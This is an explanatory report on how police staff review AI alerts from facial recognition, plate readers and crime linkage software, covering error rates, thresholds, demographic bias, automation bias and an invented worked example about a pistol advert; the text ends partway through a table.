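# Human decisions after AI alerts in police work: joining an existing investigation or starting a new one

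## From an AI alert to a police decision

Police forces hold more data than their staff can read, and many now use software to sort it first. The software compares faces with photographs of known people, reads number plates, searches images and messages, scans online adverts and looks for links between crime reports. When an item meets its criteria, the software sends a message, called an alert, to a member of staff. The face, advert, vehicle or crime report that the alert concerns is called the flagged item. Someone then decides whether to discard the flagged item, keep it as intelligence, add it to an open investigation (joining) or start a new investigation because of it (opening).

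The volume of data explains much of AI's appeal to police. In 2020 French and Dutch police dismantled EncroChat, an encrypted phone network used by organised crime groups, and investigators went on to intercept and analyse more than 115 million conversations, according to *AI and policing* (2024), a report by Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol adds that even a single smartphone holds too much data to go through without technical help. Some of these tools are AI only in a loose sense. Most of those the US Department of Justice described in *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) used conventional statistics such as regression, though software that interprets images and language was spreading.

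### The path of an alert

The path from alert to decision is best documented for live facial recognition, because police in England and Wales have official terms for it. A camera films people in a public place, and software compares each face with a watchlist, which is a set of images of people the police are looking for.

The software first finds a face in the video and turns its features into a numerical template, which it compares with each template on the watchlist. For a passing face *x* and a watchlist image *w*, it computes a similarity score *s(x, w)* and raises an alert if *s(x, w)* > *t*, where *t* is the threshold. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the threshold in some live police systems at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

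The score measures how closely two images resemble each other. A score of 0.7 is easily misread as a 70% chance that they show the same person. People choose the alert threshold. If they raise it, the tool sends fewer false positives (alerts on items that are not what the tool indicates) but misses more of the people it should find. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

The alert then reaches its first reviewers. College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for England and Wales, calls this stage adjudication. An operator at the screen helps an engagement officer on the street decide whether to approach the person. They consider the subject (a head covering, a face turned down), the surroundings (glare, rain, dim light) and the system itself. A "true alert" is only a judgement that two images show the same person. It becomes a "confirmed true alert" once an officer has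 engaged with the person and established that they are the one in the watchlist image. This distinction between comparing images and establishing identity is useful well beyond facial recognition, and many police tools only compare images.

After adjudication, the alert passes to whoever must act on it. For an arrest, the UK government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) requires the officer to form reasonable grounds that the person is responsible for an offence. The supervisor in a facial recognition deployment is an authorising officer, usually a superintendent or above, who approves the whole deployment before the first alert and does not review individual alerts. In ordinary casework, a supervisor more often becomes involved at the end, when someone wants staff for a new investigation.

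Other paths are much harder to follow. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, described a US programme in which cameras record number plates across the country and an algorithm flags unusual vehicle journeys "for human inspection". The two Associated Press reporters could not establish how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. Border Patrol agents may then pass a tip to local police, who look for a traffic offence that would justify a stop. The officer who makes the stop may know very little about what prompted the tip. Joel Babb, a Texas sheriff's deputy who stopped a driver at Border Patrol's request in 2022, testified that federal agents watch travel patterns through plate scans and other technology, and said of that technology, "I just know that they have a lot of toys". An agent at a screen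 can inspect the journeys behind an alert, but the deputy may have only a colleague's request, without the information needed to assess the grounds for it.

### Requested results and unasked alerts

Some output belongs to a case from the start. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator has an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera or a phone, and asks for a search of a database of known faces. UK forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database alone. The system returns a list of the most similar images, a trained operator examines them, and any match the operator confirms goes to the investigating officer for a further check. Police in London used the method after a knife attack on a bus driver in Tower Hamlets and identified Bradley Peek, who later received a prison sentence of more than five years. This kind of output is a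 requested result, meaning that an investigator asked for it within an open case. The human reviewer had a fairly narrow question to answer, which was whether Peek was the man in the footage.

An alert that police did not request has no existing investigation behind it. In the opinion piece *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) retells the account of a woman pulled over in September 2025 on a road trip across several US states. The officer told her that a system had flagged her driving pattern as "suspicious". Nobody had reported her for anything, so a reviewer of the alert would first have had to ask whether any offence had happened at all. Laperruque also cites reports that the Department of Homeland Security uses people's "financial activity patterns" to choose whom to stop. In July 2025, Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now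 Using AI to Report Us to Police*, criticised Flock, a private plate-reader company, for starting to offer police alerts on suspicious movement.

Much output falls between these two. A plate reader sends an alert about a stolen car unprompted, but the owner has already reported the theft and a case exists. A live watchlist alert on a man wanted for rape is similar, because the police have in effect made a standing request. Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns* contrasts the older use of plate readers, to find vehicles that police already connect with a crime, with the newer use, to generate suspects from behaviour.

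Some of Flock's recent products also make it harder to tell whether an alert joins an existing investigation or starts a new one. Officers can mark out part of a city and have cameras watch until somebody fits a description, which may be as loose as "person wearing scrubs", according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a WIRED investigation, describes another Flock tool that lets police search for people by how they move, with no plate, name or crime to start from. An officer enters the query in both cases, but there may be no existing investigation for the result to join. Whether anyone suspected a particular offence before the output appeared is therefore a better test than who started the search.

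### An advert for a pistol

In an invented example, a regional police force runs a tool that scans online marketplaces for illegal firearm sales. On a Monday morning, the tool raises an alert on an advert for a "collector's pistol, deactivated, spare parts included". The seller has posted two photographs and asks buyers to continue on a private messaging app. The advert's score is 0.81, above the force's threshold of 0.70. No one has complained about the seller.

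An analyst opens the alert. A team of detectives in the same building has spent four months investigating another seller, who used a different account name on a different marketplace but wrote much the same wording and also photographed pistols on a green cloth. The two accounts may belong to one person, or to two people who both sell illegal guns. The new seller could instead be a collector with lawful goods who copied his phrasing from other adverts. The analyst has heard of the team's case but has never read the file.

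### Four outcomes

Discarding the alert takes the analyst a few minutes. If the seller is a harmless collector, this is about the best outcome, since he never learns that the police looked at him. If he sells working guns, the sale goes ahead, and the force may never find out that the alert was right. Wrong discards tend to go unnoticed in this way, even though they harm people. According to the UK factsheet, South Wales Police used live facial recognition to find a missing 14-year-old girl at high risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. An officer who dismissed that alert would have lost a chance to protect her, perhaps without realising it.

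Keeping the item as intelligence means recording it without acting on it for now. The seller doesn't know about the entry, so can't explain it. The entry takes little storage and staff time at first, but it can turn up in later searches, and a future officer may treat its existence alone as a reason for suspicion. Officers also share this kind of information informally. Tau and Burke obtained more than 70 pages of group chats in which Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies traded tips about vehicles' journeys, and found that agents and local officers shared the home addresses and social media profiles of US citizens after stopping them.

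Joining an existing investigation seems to require few extra resources, because the detectives, the budget and the officer in charge are already in place. A correct join could give the team a second account to trace and perhaps new buyers to interview. But a person wrongly linked to the case faces the full police response to somebody else's offence. The Institute for Justice, a US public interest law firm that litigates against this kind of surveillance, lists an incident from September 2026 in Lexington, Kentucky. Police arrived at a couple's home in the middle of the night with guns drawn, after a Flock camera misidentified their truck as one from a road rage incident. The road rage incident was real, but the police had linked the wrong truck to it. A wrong join also harms the investigation, because detectives spend hours on the wrong seller and may come to misunderstand the right one.

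Opening a new investigation takes the most resources, because the force has to find staff who then leave other work undone. The Department of Justice meant this kind of problem, among others, when it warned that AI could "misdirect resources". But a well-founded new case may also stop a gun dealer whom no member of the public would have reported, which is the argument for having the tool.

A new inquiry can seriously harm an innocent person. In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a driver for a small haulage firm, for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Border Patrol had requested the stop and suggested that the vehicle might hold contraband. Officers found none, but the local officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organised criminal activity because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor said the money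 came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the cash and the vehicle. Gutierrez Lugo's employer told Tau and Burke that he had spent about $20,000 on legal fees.

Any of the four choices can be changed later. An analyst can keep the pistol advert as intelligence on Monday and pass it to the detectives on Thursday, and a new investigation can merge with an old one. But some steps, especially an arrest, are hard to reverse.

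### Two ways to misjudge a tool

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a tool's output. It can lead a person to act on a wrong alert, as when the analyst sees a score of 0.81, assumes that the software has recognised a working firearm, and sends the collector's name to the detectives. It can also lead a person to miss something the tool did not flag. Suppose a second advert, for a real gun, scores 0.66, too low to trigger an alert. The analyst doesn't look for it because they have come to treat an empty alert queue as proof that no real guns are for sale on the marketplace.

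Under-reliance is the opposite failure: ignoring or discounting output that is right. An analyst who has cleared forty useless alerts about toy guns may close the next one unread. CNIL, the French data protection authority, observes in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024) that blindly accepting a system's suggestions or rejecting them on principle can lead to worse decisions than the system would have made alone. A bad result does not prove that either bias caused it, because a careful reviewer with poor information can also get it wrong.

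Meaningful human intervention protects against both. It means review by a person who has the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result, and who uses them. The law firm DLA Piper gives nearly the same list and adds independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wrote a more specific *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) for EU institutions, not for police forces. It asks whether the job description expressly allows the reviewer to override the system, whether each shift has a maximum workload, and whether the reviewer receives the reasons for an output in plain language.

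Reviewers often lack one of these things. Laperruque cites an immigration officer's testimony about a raid that followed a lead from ELITE, a tool that maps possible deportation targets in the US and scores how likely an address is to be correct. The officer said he did not know what data the recommendation came from. He could presumably have declined to act on it, but he had little information with which to assess it. Reviewers can also have little authority. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that people hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right.

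Sources disagree about this definition. The UK factsheet states that facial recognition "is not automated decision making" because officers and trained operators always decide how to use a match. EDPS is stricter and considers the process automatic in effect if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, whoever signs it off. On that view, a signature is weak evidence that a human made the decision, and one has to look at what the reviewer did before signing.

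### Intelligence and evidence

Intelligence guides further inquiry, while evidence can be used to prove a fact in court. The UK factsheet describes a retrospective facial recognition match as "only ever one piece of intelligence". In the US, by contrast, immigration officials have described a match from their face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, as "definitive", according to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. He said they also told the committee that an officer may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts the match. If his account is right, officers may trust the app over the kind of document that would normally be used to check its result.

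Investigators generally need corroboration to turn intelligence into evidence, meaning support from a source that does not depend on the alert. A second officer who looks at the same score and agrees with it does not provide corroboration. Independent material can also count against an alert. According to the Institute for Justice, police accused a driver in Reidsville, North Carolina, of reckless driving based on a Flock capture in August 2026. He cleared himself with a Wendy's receipt that placed him somewhere else.

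The alert on the pistol advert is intelligence at most. Police cannot tell from its score of 0.81 whether the gun fires, or from the green cloth in the photographs who owns the account.

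## How likely an alert is to be right

Police forces usually report a tool's errors as a share of everything the tool examined, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are right. That share can be low even when the reported error rate is tiny. Nearly everyone who walks past a police camera is of no interest to the police, so even a tiny error rate produces some false positives in a big enough crowd.

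Western Australia Police Force trialled live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026, using cameras on or near marked vehicles. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, of which 9 were incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the number of incorrect alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate is 3.1%, or about one in 32.

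Eurasia Review's opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* used the force's interim figures of about 905,000 faces, 209 alerts and 8 errors. The errors were 0.0009% of faces and 3.8% of alerts. The piece calls for police to publish errors as a share of both faces and alerts, along with the interventions that followed. The last 83 alerts of the trial added only one error, so the share of alerts that were wrong fell, but with so few errors, one more or fewer changes the rate noticeably.

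### Calculating the share of correct alerts

The share depends on three quantities. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all items examined that really are what the tool looks for. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those items that the tool flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of all other items that it flags by mistake. Then:

share of alerts that are right = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

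The top line counts the right alerts, and the bottom line counts all alerts, right and wrong.

eCommerceNews Australia reported an example from Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group. If 100,000 people pass through a transport hub and the false positive rate is 0.1%, the system will raise 100 false alarms. The share of alerts that are right also depends on how many of those people the police want, which the example does not include. Suppose the police want 20 of them and the system detects 90% of those 20. It will raise 18 correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones, so about 15% of its alerts will be right, even though it correctly ignores 99.9% of the people nobody is looking for. The table keeps the same invented error rates and changes only the number of wanted people.

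| Wanted people per 100,000 | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 20 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 100 | 2% |

Real deployments differ in the same way. In London, the Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, and POST counts 2,067 of them as true. About 0.5% were therefore wrong, roughly a sixth of the Western Australian share, even though Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) named the algorithm the Met uses, NEC's NeoFace M40, as its choice for the trial. London's false positive rate, 0.0003% of faces, was about half of Western Australia's. London's cameras also found wanted people more often, with about one face in 1,600 leading to a correct alert (worked back from POST's rounded rate), compared with one in 4,900 in Western Australia.

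The share of alerts that are wrong can change from one week to the next with the same equipment. In the first week of the Western Australian trial, 131,478 faces produced 33 alerts, one of them false, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Unreliable Facial Recognition Technology Will Soon Be Used by Police Nationwide*. Three later deployments at the Perth Royal Show scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts. At the trial's average false positive rate, about 1.5 of those 15 alerts would be wrong, or 10%, compared with about 3% in the first week. Both percentages are estimates rather than counts of actual errors, but an officer at the show had more reason to doubt an alert.

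The trial totals leave out any wanted people the cameras missed. The 283 right alerts could be for 283 of 300 wanted people who walked past, or 283 of 600. Either way, 97% of the alerts would be right, but in the second case the system would have missed more than half of the wanted people.

Small trials can also make a system look more accurate than the evidence supports. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) covers a trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead, where the system scanned about 7,500 faces and produced two alerts, both correct. But a system with a false positive rate of 0.04%, about 60 times Western Australia's, would have about a 5% chance of scanning that many faces without a false alert.

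### Why a search returns somebody even when the right person is absent

Retrospective facial recognition, unlike a live system, can run without a similarity threshold. The software then returns a candidate list, which is a fixed number of the database images most similar to the investigator's picture (the probe image). It returns this list even if the database has no picture of the right person.

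In *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), the US standards agency NIST calls a search with a threshold of zero "investigation" and a search with a higher threshold "identification". For an investigator, the base rate is the chance that the person in the probe image is in the database. If the police have never photographed that person, every candidate is wrong, however similar the top one looks.

A larger database also produces more false matches. If a database holds *N* images of other people, and the software wrongly matches two different people at an average rate of *m* per comparison, the expected number of false matches in one search is *N* × *m*. If *m* were one in a million, a watchlist of 4,000 images would produce 0.004 false matches per face, or one for every 250 faces. The Police National Database, which has about 19 million custody images according to the Home Office's *Summary*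 (2025), would produce about 19 false matches per search, and at most one person in it could be the right one. A larger database is also likely to contain a closer lookalike, whom a human reviewer will find harder to reject.

### The test of the Police National Database search

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the search software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, for the Home Office and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL took photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets and searched for matches among about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs. The database contained another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

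With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 (99.9%) of the 3,513 searches that had a right answer. The other 3,914 searches had none, so any candidate the software returned for them without a threshold would have been a false positive.

NPL therefore repeated the analysis at several thresholds. In the table, "found" is the share of searches that returned the right person when the database contained them. The other columns show the share of searches that produced a false positive when the person was not in the database, first for everyone and then by the group of the person in the probe image.

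| Threshold | Found | False positives, all | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
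| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The formula for alerts also applies here. Suppose half of all probe images show someone who is in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, about 97% of the searches that return a match would include the right person, and at 0.70 about 75% would. If only one probe image in ten shows someone in the database, those figures drop to 80% and 25%.

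At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was almost 100 times that for white women. The differences between white volunteers and the Black and Asian groups were far too large to be due to chance. The exact ratio is much less certain, because the test included only 60 Black women and the rate for white women is based on very few errors.

In a retrospective search, a false match harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect. NPL found that most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so the people police search for can affect the make-up of the candidate lists more than the software's bias does. At a threshold of 0.70, white men made up 4% of the top wrong candidates when probe images came equally from all six groups, and 29% when NPL weighted the images to match arrest numbers.

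Real searches are harder than the test. The volunteers' faces were large and in focus, while police often have just a blurred frame from a security camera. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* counted 3,813 Scottish searches of the national database in 2023–24. About 2% of Scottish searches gave a match. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes this low rate to poor images, though some of the people may not have been in the database. The live database is also about 100 times larger than the test one. If false matches rose in proportion to database size, the 2.7% rate at 0.80 would become roughly three false matches per search. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that police should not apply the laboratory's percentages directly to casework.

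### What a higher threshold gains and loses

On NPL's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive but lost about 7% of the correct matches. At 0.90, the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. The people a search misses may be offenders or missing persons.

Police chiefs have already tried a higher threshold. The Home Office had NPL's draft findings by March 2024, according to minister Sarah Jones's parliamentary answer *Police* (2026). Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered the threshold raised. The share of searches that returned potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of getting fewer leads,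 and the council reversed the change the following month.

The argument for the reversal is that police were losing real suspects. DESIblitz quoted the council's lead for the database as saying that the reversal was meant to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm" and that the council had reissued its training and guidance. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's facial recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only to people prepared to accept its biases. The figures of 56% and 14% can't settle the argument, because they count all potential matches, whether right or wrong. On NPL's sharp photographs, a higher threshold lost few correct matches, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But correct matches from poor images also score low, so some of the lost leads were probably good. The council would need to know how many of the lost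 candidates were the right person to tell how many real suspects police were losing.

Jones (2026), in a later answer also titled *Police*, said that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what it is. The Home Office's summary puts the detection rate at the operational setting above 99%. In NPL's table, rates that high occur at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, so the operational threshold may be in that range, where false positives are no longer rare.

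The Cognitec version dates from 2020, and the company has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. NPL ran it on the same photographs for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025). Idemia's scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's and can't be compared with them. The highest score for a wrong top candidate was 3,051 and the lowest score for a right match was 3,981. Any threshold between the two, such as 3,500, gave no false positives or false negatives for any group.

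Differences between groups reappeared when NPL moved the threshold out of that gap. At a threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 95% of Black men and 90% of Black women. The gap could shrink or vanish with poorer images and 19 million photographs, which are much more likely to include a close lookalike. In March 2026 Jones said that police would test the new system in the coming months. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's account of a November 2026 inspection, police were still using the old algorithm.

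### Tools without a published test

Most police tools have no report like NPL's. In the invented case of the pistol advert, the analyst has only a score of 0.81 and a threshold of 0.70. The force could still estimate the share of right alerts from its own records, by checking how many earlier alerts with similar scores involved illegal guns. If 12 out of 80 did, the analyst should start from a 15% chance that the alert is right, even though its score is 0.81.

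Such records show whether an alert was right only if somebody pursued it. If analysts discard the least promising alerts, a larger share of the rest will involve real guns, and 15% will be too high for alerts in general. To correct for this, the force would have to investigate a random sample of the discarded alerts. It would also have to investigate a sample of adverts that scored below 0.70 to learn how many guns the tool misses. The estimate will also go out of date when the force adds a new marketplace or sellers change their wording.

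The 15% applies to a typical alert with that score, but this advert has two unusual details, the green cloth and the familiar phrasing. The fewer unconnected sellers share these details, the more the analyst should adjust that estimate.

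## Adding a flagged item to an existing investigation

Even if the pistol in the advert works, the advert belongs in the detectives' case only if their suspect, or somebody working with him, posted it. Police use the term crime linkage for judging whether the same person or group committed two or more offences. DNA or fingerprints can link crimes directly, but many offenders leave neither, so analysts also compare how offenders behave.

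Behaviour can link crimes only if offenders are both consistent (they repeat some of what they do) and distinctive (other offenders don't do the same things). A burglar who always climbs in through a back window is consistent, but the habit does little to identify him if most burglars in the city do the same.

### How software compares two offences

Linkage software usually compares offences in pairs. It measures how much the behaviour overlaps, how far apart the offences were in distance and time, and how closely any descriptions match. A model trained on pairs whose offenders are known then combines these measurements into a score.

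One common measure of overlap is the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of behaviours that two offences share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose analysts recorded six behaviours in one burglary and five in another, with four appearing in both. The two burglaries have seven different behaviours in total, so J is 4/7, or 0.57.

The standard way to turn similarities into a probability is logistic regression, according to Judd, Tansell and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Crime Linkage*. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the similarities for a pair, then:

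probability of a link = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*s*₁ + *b*₂*s*₂ + …))

The model learns the constant *a* and the weights *b* from solved cases. The method appeals to police largely because anyone can read the weights and see, for instance, that distance matters more than time of day.

Newer models can also learn from combinations of features. Zhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network*, built one with data from the Serious Crime Analysis Section, the unit of the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) that links serious sexual offences. They described each offence with 446 yes-or-no features, such as whether the offender used a weapon. Two identical neural networks each compress one offence of a pair into eight numbers. In training, the networks learn to place offences by the same person close together and offences by different people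 far apart. For a new pair, the software measures the distance *D* between the two sets of numbers and computes a score:

*S* = e^(−*D* / 3.33)

Two offences at the same point score 1, and two at a distance of 3.33 score 0.37. The formula only converts a distance to a number from 0 to 1, although Zhan and colleagues call the result a probability.

The data also have gaps. About 91% of the entries are zeros, and a zero can mean either that the offender did not do something or that nobody recorded it.

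### Patternizr in New York

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) began routinely using a linkage tool called Patternizr in December 2016. Its developers, Chohlas-Wood and Levine, wrote in *A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns* (2019) that they knew of no earlier tool of this kind in use at a police force. Until then, investigators reading a crime report had to remember similar ones. They concentrated on recent crimes in their own precincts, so they found it especially hard to spot a series spread across the city.

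When an investigator runs Patternizr on a crime report, it lists the most similar crimes on record, ten at a time. It makes more than 30 comparisons for each pair of crimes, covering location, date and time, categories such as the weapon and type of premises, the number of suspects and their height and weight, and the wording of the reports. A match on a rare category counts for more than a match on a common one. The developers left out suspects' race and gender. They also left out precinct boundaries, to encourage matches across precincts.

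Chohlas-Wood and Levine trained separate random forests, which combine the results of hundreds of decision trees, for burglary, robbery and grand larceny (theft of more valuable property). Each model learned from about 10,000 patterns, or groups of related crimes, from 2006 to 2015. Investigators had put many of these patterns together by hand, and others were crimes of the same type for which police had arrested one person within two days.

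For each crime type, the developers tested the model on 150 patterns that were not used to train it. They picked one crime from each pattern and checked where the model ranked the others.

| Crime type | All the other crimes ranked first | At least one in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 37% | 82% |
| Robbery | 26% | 78% |
| Grand larceny | 27% | 76% |

These are good results for a search through hundreds of thousands of reports, but every search in the test started from a crime that belonged to a known pattern. Patternizr also returns a top ten for a one-off burglary, just as a face search without a threshold returns candidates when the right person is absent. The test also treated police patterns as correct, so the model's score fell when it found a real link that investigators had missed and rose when it repeated one of their wrong groupings.

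Like facial recognition scores, Patternizr's scores are easy to misread as probabilities, especially if investigators see them as percentages. Fewer than one in ten million possible burglary pairs belong to a known pattern. To make training practical, the developers discarded most of the unrelated pairs, which raised the share of linked pairs to 0.2%, about 25,000 times the real figure. Unless someone corrects for this, the model's scores will be far higher than the real chance that two burglaries are linked.

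In one case, a man caught shoplifting power drills injured an employee with a hypodermic needle. An analyst ran the report through Patternizr, which returned a robbery in a distant precinct where a man shoplifting a drill had threatened an employee with a needle. Investigators joined the two crimes with two other larcenies, and police arrested a man who later pleaded guilty to larceny and felony assault.

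Each week in the first half of 2018, staff ran about 400 reports through Patternizr and used it to create more than 90 preliminary patterns. Specialist units had not yet reviewed these patterns, so the figure measures how much staff used the tool rather than how often the links were right.

### Why most suggested links are wrong

Researchers often grade linkage models by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked one. Guessing gives 50%. On the NCA data, the best version of the model by Zhan and colleagues had an AUC of 84%, compared with 75% for logistic regression. On a smaller set of simpler offences, logistic regression did slightly better, at 86% compared with 85%.

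Even a model with a high AUC can flag mostly unlinked pairs, because so few pairs are linked. Zhan and colleagues also tested their model on 1,165 solved offences from 2021 to 2025, a period after the one covered by its training data. These offences form 678,030 possible pairs, of which 68 were linked. The version with the fewest false positives found 29 of the 68 links and wrongly flagged 97,013 other pairs. About one in 3,300 flagged pairs was a real link, compared with one in 10,000 pairs picked at random. Another version found 53 of the links.

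A tool like this can help an analyst decide what to read first, because it rules out about 86% of the pairs. But it also rules out 39 of the 68 real links, and its output is far from enough to justify adding a crime to a case.

Unsolved crimes may be even harder to link. Models are trained mostly on series that police have already solved or that DNA has linked, and those offenders may behave differently from the ones who remain unidentified. *Linking serial sexual offences* (2019) reported an AUC of 86%, which fell to 85% when the sample included one-off offences and unsolved series. The AUC was 79% for a sample of only unsolved series that DNA had linked.

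Online offences lack some of the best clues for linking cases. Judd and colleagues worked with 361 reports of romance fraud, in which a fraudster pretends to love someone to take their money. The reports often left out the suspect's location, and times were generally missing or unreliable. Only 61 cases were solved, which gave 1,830 pairs of cases to train and test on.

Judd and colleagues recommended the model that found the most links. Working back from their percentages, it found 15 of the 18 linked pairs in the test and wrongly flagged 190 unlinked pairs, so 7% of its suggested links were right. A simple logistic regression found only five of the 18. The recommended model's AUC was 49.55%, no better than guessing, even though the researchers had tuned its settings on the test pairs, which tends to inflate the result. The pistol advert is more like these frauds than a burglary, because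 the analyst doesn't know where the seller lives or when he took the photographs.

### How six analysts used a linkage tool

When most suggestions are wrong, how people check them matters a great deal. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, observed six analysts in the NCA unit using LATIS, a tool the researchers developed with the agency. The unit's database covers about 37,000 sexual offences by strangers. An analyst selects one, the index offence, and LATIS ranks the others by their predicted probability of being linked to it.

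Coloured cells show how much each of five features contributed to the prediction: similar behaviour, distance, days between the offences, time of day and victims' ages. The analyst can also open a behavioural matrix, a grid of the recorded behaviours that the offences share. The matrix doesn't depend on the model's predictions, and analysts made such grids by hand before they had the tool.

Three analysts and three senior analysts volunteered. They worked on real crime series at a secure site, usually for 75 to 120 minutes at a time. Four completed three sessions and two completed two, for a total of 16. Each session had a new index offence and a list of the 20 highest-ranked candidates. Every list contained at least one crime that was really linked, but neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew this. The researchers took notes, tracked the analysts' eye movements, logged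 their use of the matrix and gave them questionnaires after each session.

The analysts looked most at the case reference numbers, which they used to find the full records in other databases, and next most at the columns for distance and behaviour. Partway down the list, they stopped looking at the probabilities but kept looking at distance and behaviour, so they were probably not just following the model's ranking.

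The analysts opened the matrix 279 times, and in 12 of the 16 sessions they opened it at least ten times. On 260 of those occasions they compared the index offence with a single candidate. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that analysts frequently checked the AI's suggestions against behavioural evidence. This fairly describes most of the group, but one analyst opened the matrix four times in the first session and only once in each of the next two, for 19 and 11 seconds. That person may have checked the candidates in another database, where the eye-tracker could not record this.

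The average opening fell from 2.5 minutes in the first session to 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Woodhams and colleagues attribute this to growing familiarity and to a more complex offence in the first session. The analysts could also have become less careful, and the log can't be used to tell these explanations apart. Two people missed the third session, and among the four who completed all three, the average fell from 2.2 minutes to 1.2 and then rose to 1.6. An open window is also an imperfect sign of reading, since one analyst had the matrix open for a total of 129 minutes in one session.

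In the questionnaires, the analysts rated LATIS highly for ease of use but disagreed about how useful it was. They also noticed that one of its charts showed incorrect data, so at least some of them were evidently looking at the output critically. The researchers had to discard the results for that chart.

A more serious gap is that Woodhams and colleagues do not report whether the analysts picked out the linked crimes. The results show that the analysts checked the suggestions, but not that checking led them to the right answer. No group did the same task without LATIS. Every list also included a real link, so the study did not test what analysts do when all 20 candidates are wrong, which is when trusting the tool would do the most harm. The six analysts were volunteers from the unit the researchers had built the tool for, and they knew they were being watched.

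### Three explanations for the pistol advert

Real systems already search for adverts like the invented one. *CEASEFIRE* (Cani, Mademlis and colleagues, 2024) describes an EU-funded project to detect online firearms trafficking and link the digital traces to real people. The project involves nine law enforcement agencies, and its tools analyse images, text and cryptocurrency payments.

The analyst with the pistol advert is considering whether the new seller is the person in the detectives' case, another offender, or someone who has committed no offence. In this example, all the numbers are illustrative. About 15% of earlier alerts with similar scores involved illegal guns. The advert's wording resembles that of a known gun seller, so suppose the analyst raises the probability to 30% before looking at the photographs. The analyst gives 5% to the person in the detectives' case, 25% to another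 offender, and the remaining 70% to no offence.

The analyst then considers the green cloth. If the detectives' suspect posted the advert, he probably used his cloth again, so the analyst puts the chance of seeing it at 0.6. Perhaps one in 50 other sellers, lawful or not, photographs a gun on a green cloth, a chance of 0.02. To get the new probabilities, the analyst multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of seeing the cloth, then divides each result by their total, 0.049.

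| Explanation | Before the cloth | Chance of a green cloth | Product | After the cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same seller | 5% | 0.6 | 0.030 | 61% |
| Another offender | 25% | 0.02 | 0.005 | 10% |
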